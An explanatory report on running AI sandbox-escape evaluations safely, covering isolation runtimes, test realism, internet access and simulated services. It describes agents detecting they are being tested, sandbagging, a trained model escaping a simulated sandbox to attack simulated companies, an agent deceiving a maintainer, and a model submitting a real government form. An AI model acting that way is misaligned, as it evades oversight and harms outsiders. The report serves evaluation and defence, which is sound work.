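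Review costs much more when something has gone wrong. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident, and METR (2026) estimates that the work used about $400,000 in API credits, which METR received free. That is more than 30 times the larger budget above. According to its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic kept costs down in its own search of 481 million transcripts by first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total.

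Security work on the surrounding systems also takes people away from other projects. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a company-wide effort that began before the July incidents, and only part of that effort can be attributed to safe evaluation. According to its August account, the company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring.

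### How closely the test matches a real system

A safe test is useful only if its result applies to the system someone wants to protect. Putting an ordinary container inside a VM has fairly little effect on this, because companies that rent cloud machines often run their containers that way already. Changing the layer directly under the container matters more.

gVisor is the clearest case, because it replaces the Linux kernel. According to METR, an agent that looks up the kernel version inside it finds "4.19.0-gvisor", and the list of the kernel's internal addresses, which exploits often use, is empty. A failed escape is then evidence about gVisor. That is exactly what a company that uses gVisor in production wants to know, but it would be misleading for one that uses plain containers.

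A VM can also block an exploit by storing files differently. In July 2026, Red Hat ran a public exploit for a flaw in the way Linux caches files. In an ordinary container, the exploit altered a harmless test file, and a second container on the same machine read the altered version. In a Kata VM, the file did not change. Red Hat attributes this to the file-sharing system Kata used, which prevented the guest from accessing the host's cached copies.

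An evaluator who planted this flaw in such a VM could easily mistake the exploit's failure for a lack of skill in the agent. Knowing the runtime's name isn't enough to predict whether the exploit will work, since METR's version of Kata copies images onto the VM's own disk, where the exploit might behave differently. Evaluators should therefore run the reference solution on the exact setup the agents will face, after every change to the isolation.

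The planted flaws also differ from those in a well-maintained system. SandboxEscapeBench's configuration mistakes can occur on a fully patched machine, but operators have had years to fix the software bugs it uses. Success on the tasks with those bugs mainly measures how well a model can exploit an unpatched flaw. A patched system may still be vulnerable to the same model, because it can contain flaws nobody has found yet. The flaw in Red Hat's test had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it.

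Marchand and colleagues warn against treating their scores as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended production system. Nobody monitors the benchmark's containers, but a real security team might notice the port scans and failed exploits before the agent succeeded. An evaluator could estimate this effect by replaying the logs of successful runs through a company's alarms and checking which ones would have gone off before the agent read the flag.

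Other simplifications probably make the models look weaker. The agents had no long-term memory, planning tools or web search, and Marchand and colleagues expect that better agent designs could raise the scores. Closing the network would make the models look weaker still, because an attacker can normally look up documentation and download tools. It would also undermine the comparison with human experts, because the benchmark's time estimates assume that the expert can look up reference material online.

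### What an agent learned about AISI

Isolation can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In the OpenClaw experiment, AISI's researchers prompted the agent in several rounds and tried to harden the sandbox after each one. The table lists the source of each discovery.

| What the agent examined | What it worked out |
|---|---|
| Domain names in network settings and security certificates | That AISI was running it |
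| A username in the container's settings for name lookups | An AISI employee's full name |
| Hardware identifiers and system version strings | The cloud provider and the specific hardware |
| Its own configuration files | How AISI routes and authenticates requests to models |
| More than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, returned by one request | A timeline of AISI's research themes |

Hardening worked only briefly because the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It combined that information with its existing knowledge of AISI's work to conclude that it was in an evaluation.

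The study shows that an agent could find this information if it looked. The researchers told the agent to look, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would do so during another task. AISI also studied only one agent, on its own platform, and other evaluators may leave more or fewer clues.

Some of the clues came from running OpenClaw inside the sandbox, where it needed configuration files and a connection to the models. In SandboxEscapeBench, the harness calls the model from outside, so the sandbox needs neither. Hardware identifiers are harder to hide, and they matter in an escape test because they can help an agent guess which hypervisor it would have to attack. An agent that has left the container can also read the settings of the VM, so removing names and addresses only from the container image leaves any in the VM exposed.

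### When an agent recognises a test

A model that knows it is in a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In an escape test, this would make the container look stronger than it is. The model might also behave better than usual because it expects someone to read the transcript, or worse because it thinks nothing it does can cause harm.

Some evidence supports the last two possibilities. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic's fake-internet test fits the other possibility, because the models acted harmfully only after deciding that something was fake.

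Models can also mistake real systems for staged ones. During the real PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged, according to Anthropic's first report. It also distrusted genuine security certificates because it did not recognise their issuers.

Hiding the test would be pointless in SandboxEscapeBench, since the prompt tells the agent that it is playing "an escape game". The benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, so the main threat to its results is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Giving the model the reference solution to run helps a little, because a model that fails with a working script is either unwilling or facing a broken task. But a model that pretended not to find the flaw would look the same as one that couldn't find it.

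Tests of what agents do unprompted, such as Siren, depend much more on what the agent believes. Removing every identifying detail may not help because, as AISI points out, an unusually empty environment is itself a clue. Filling the sandbox with convincing files, accounts and company names instead creates a safety problem if the outer sandbox fails, because an agent used to realistic fakes has less reason to think that a real company's server is real. Anthropic notes that cyber tests commonly include such details, so a model could not tell from a realistic target that it had left the exercise.

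### The dispute over internet access

The same conflict between realism and safety is greatest when deciding whether to give the model open internet access. AISI allowed it in its July tests partly because a capable human attacker would have it. If an offline test makes a model look harmless, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. On this view, accepting some risk during a supervised test is better than facing a larger risk after release.

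The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing. Given that the developers' cyber safeguards were also switched off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets (Willison, 2026). His criticism is fair about internet access, but AISI had isolated the agents' VMs from its other systems.

The tasks also seem to weaken the case for internet access. The security company NeuralTrust says in its summary of AISI's technical report that agents could have solved both cyber ranges without the open internet. The agents' VMs ran Kali Linux, which comes with many hacking tools, and an evaluator could have added any missing ones beforehand.

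AISI now accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits in its incident report that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. Anthropic called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk, then cut off live access in all its internal evaluations in October. The Tribune reports that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline as a result.

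Another reason for caution is that evaluators and developers benefit from a more realistic score, but the risk can fall on people who had not agreed to take part, such as the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive. A test inside a closed network can still fail, but the failure is less likely to harm people outside the test.

The argument against open internet access is strong for container escape tests, because the weakness and the flag are both inside the VM. It is less clear-cut for tests of how agents handle hostile web pages or outside services, where the internet is part of what the evaluator wants to study. Evaluators could measure how much realism an escape test loses offline by running the same tasks with no network, with a stock of tools installed, and with a few permitted sites, then comparing the scores. No such comparison seems to exist for SandboxEscapeBench.

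### Simulated services, recorded content and narrow permissions

Three compromises keep some of the realism without opening the whole internet.

| Approach | What it preserves | What it loses | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | Interaction, such as sending a message and getting a reply | Responses that nobody programmed | The simulated service |
| Recorded content | Real documents and tools, identical in every run | Anything missing from the copy | Very little, if the agent cannot reach the original |
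| Narrow permissions | Current content from chosen hosts | The rest of the internet | Those hosts, and whatever the agent can send them |

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for office and programming agents, uses the first approach. Its harness starts imitation email, scheduling and customer-record services outside the agent's container. Each service logs every request, so the evaluator can check what the agent did without trusting the agent's own account. The harness resets the logs between runs. In an escape test, an imitation service is one more program the agent could attack, so it needs its own VM with no route to any real system.

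Anthropic has taken simulation further by having a second language model make up the result of every tool call. It tested a model this way after deliberately training it in 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, with no real machine at risk. This is a good way to study whether a model would try to escape, but it can't show whether the escape would work, because there is no real kernel to exploit and the second model may be wrong about how one would respond.

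Recorded content works well for manuals, software packages and web pages that the agent only has to read. It also makes scores easier to compare, because every agent gets the same material. But the copy goes out of date, and it protects outsiders only if the agent cannot reach the original. Search Engine Journal reports that an unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. On a closed network, the model would have failed the task because it could not have reached the real form.

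Narrow network permissions suit tests that need live information from a few known hosts, but they break tools that need broader access. At Hawk's *strict* level, a sandbox can normally reach an allowed host only on the two standard web ports, so a program that uses any other port fails.

When a test has to involve a real service, a person can approve the step that affects other people. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that prepared an app for Apple's real App Store from inside a VM. The researchers held two dry runs to find faults in the setup and required their approval before the app's release. They still had to restart the agent's software once after a crash, and Apple's controls blocked the agent from approving sensitive dialogs such as two-factor authentication prompts. This much supervision is practical for a single run, but it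 would take a lot of staff time for the 90 runs of an escape benchmark.
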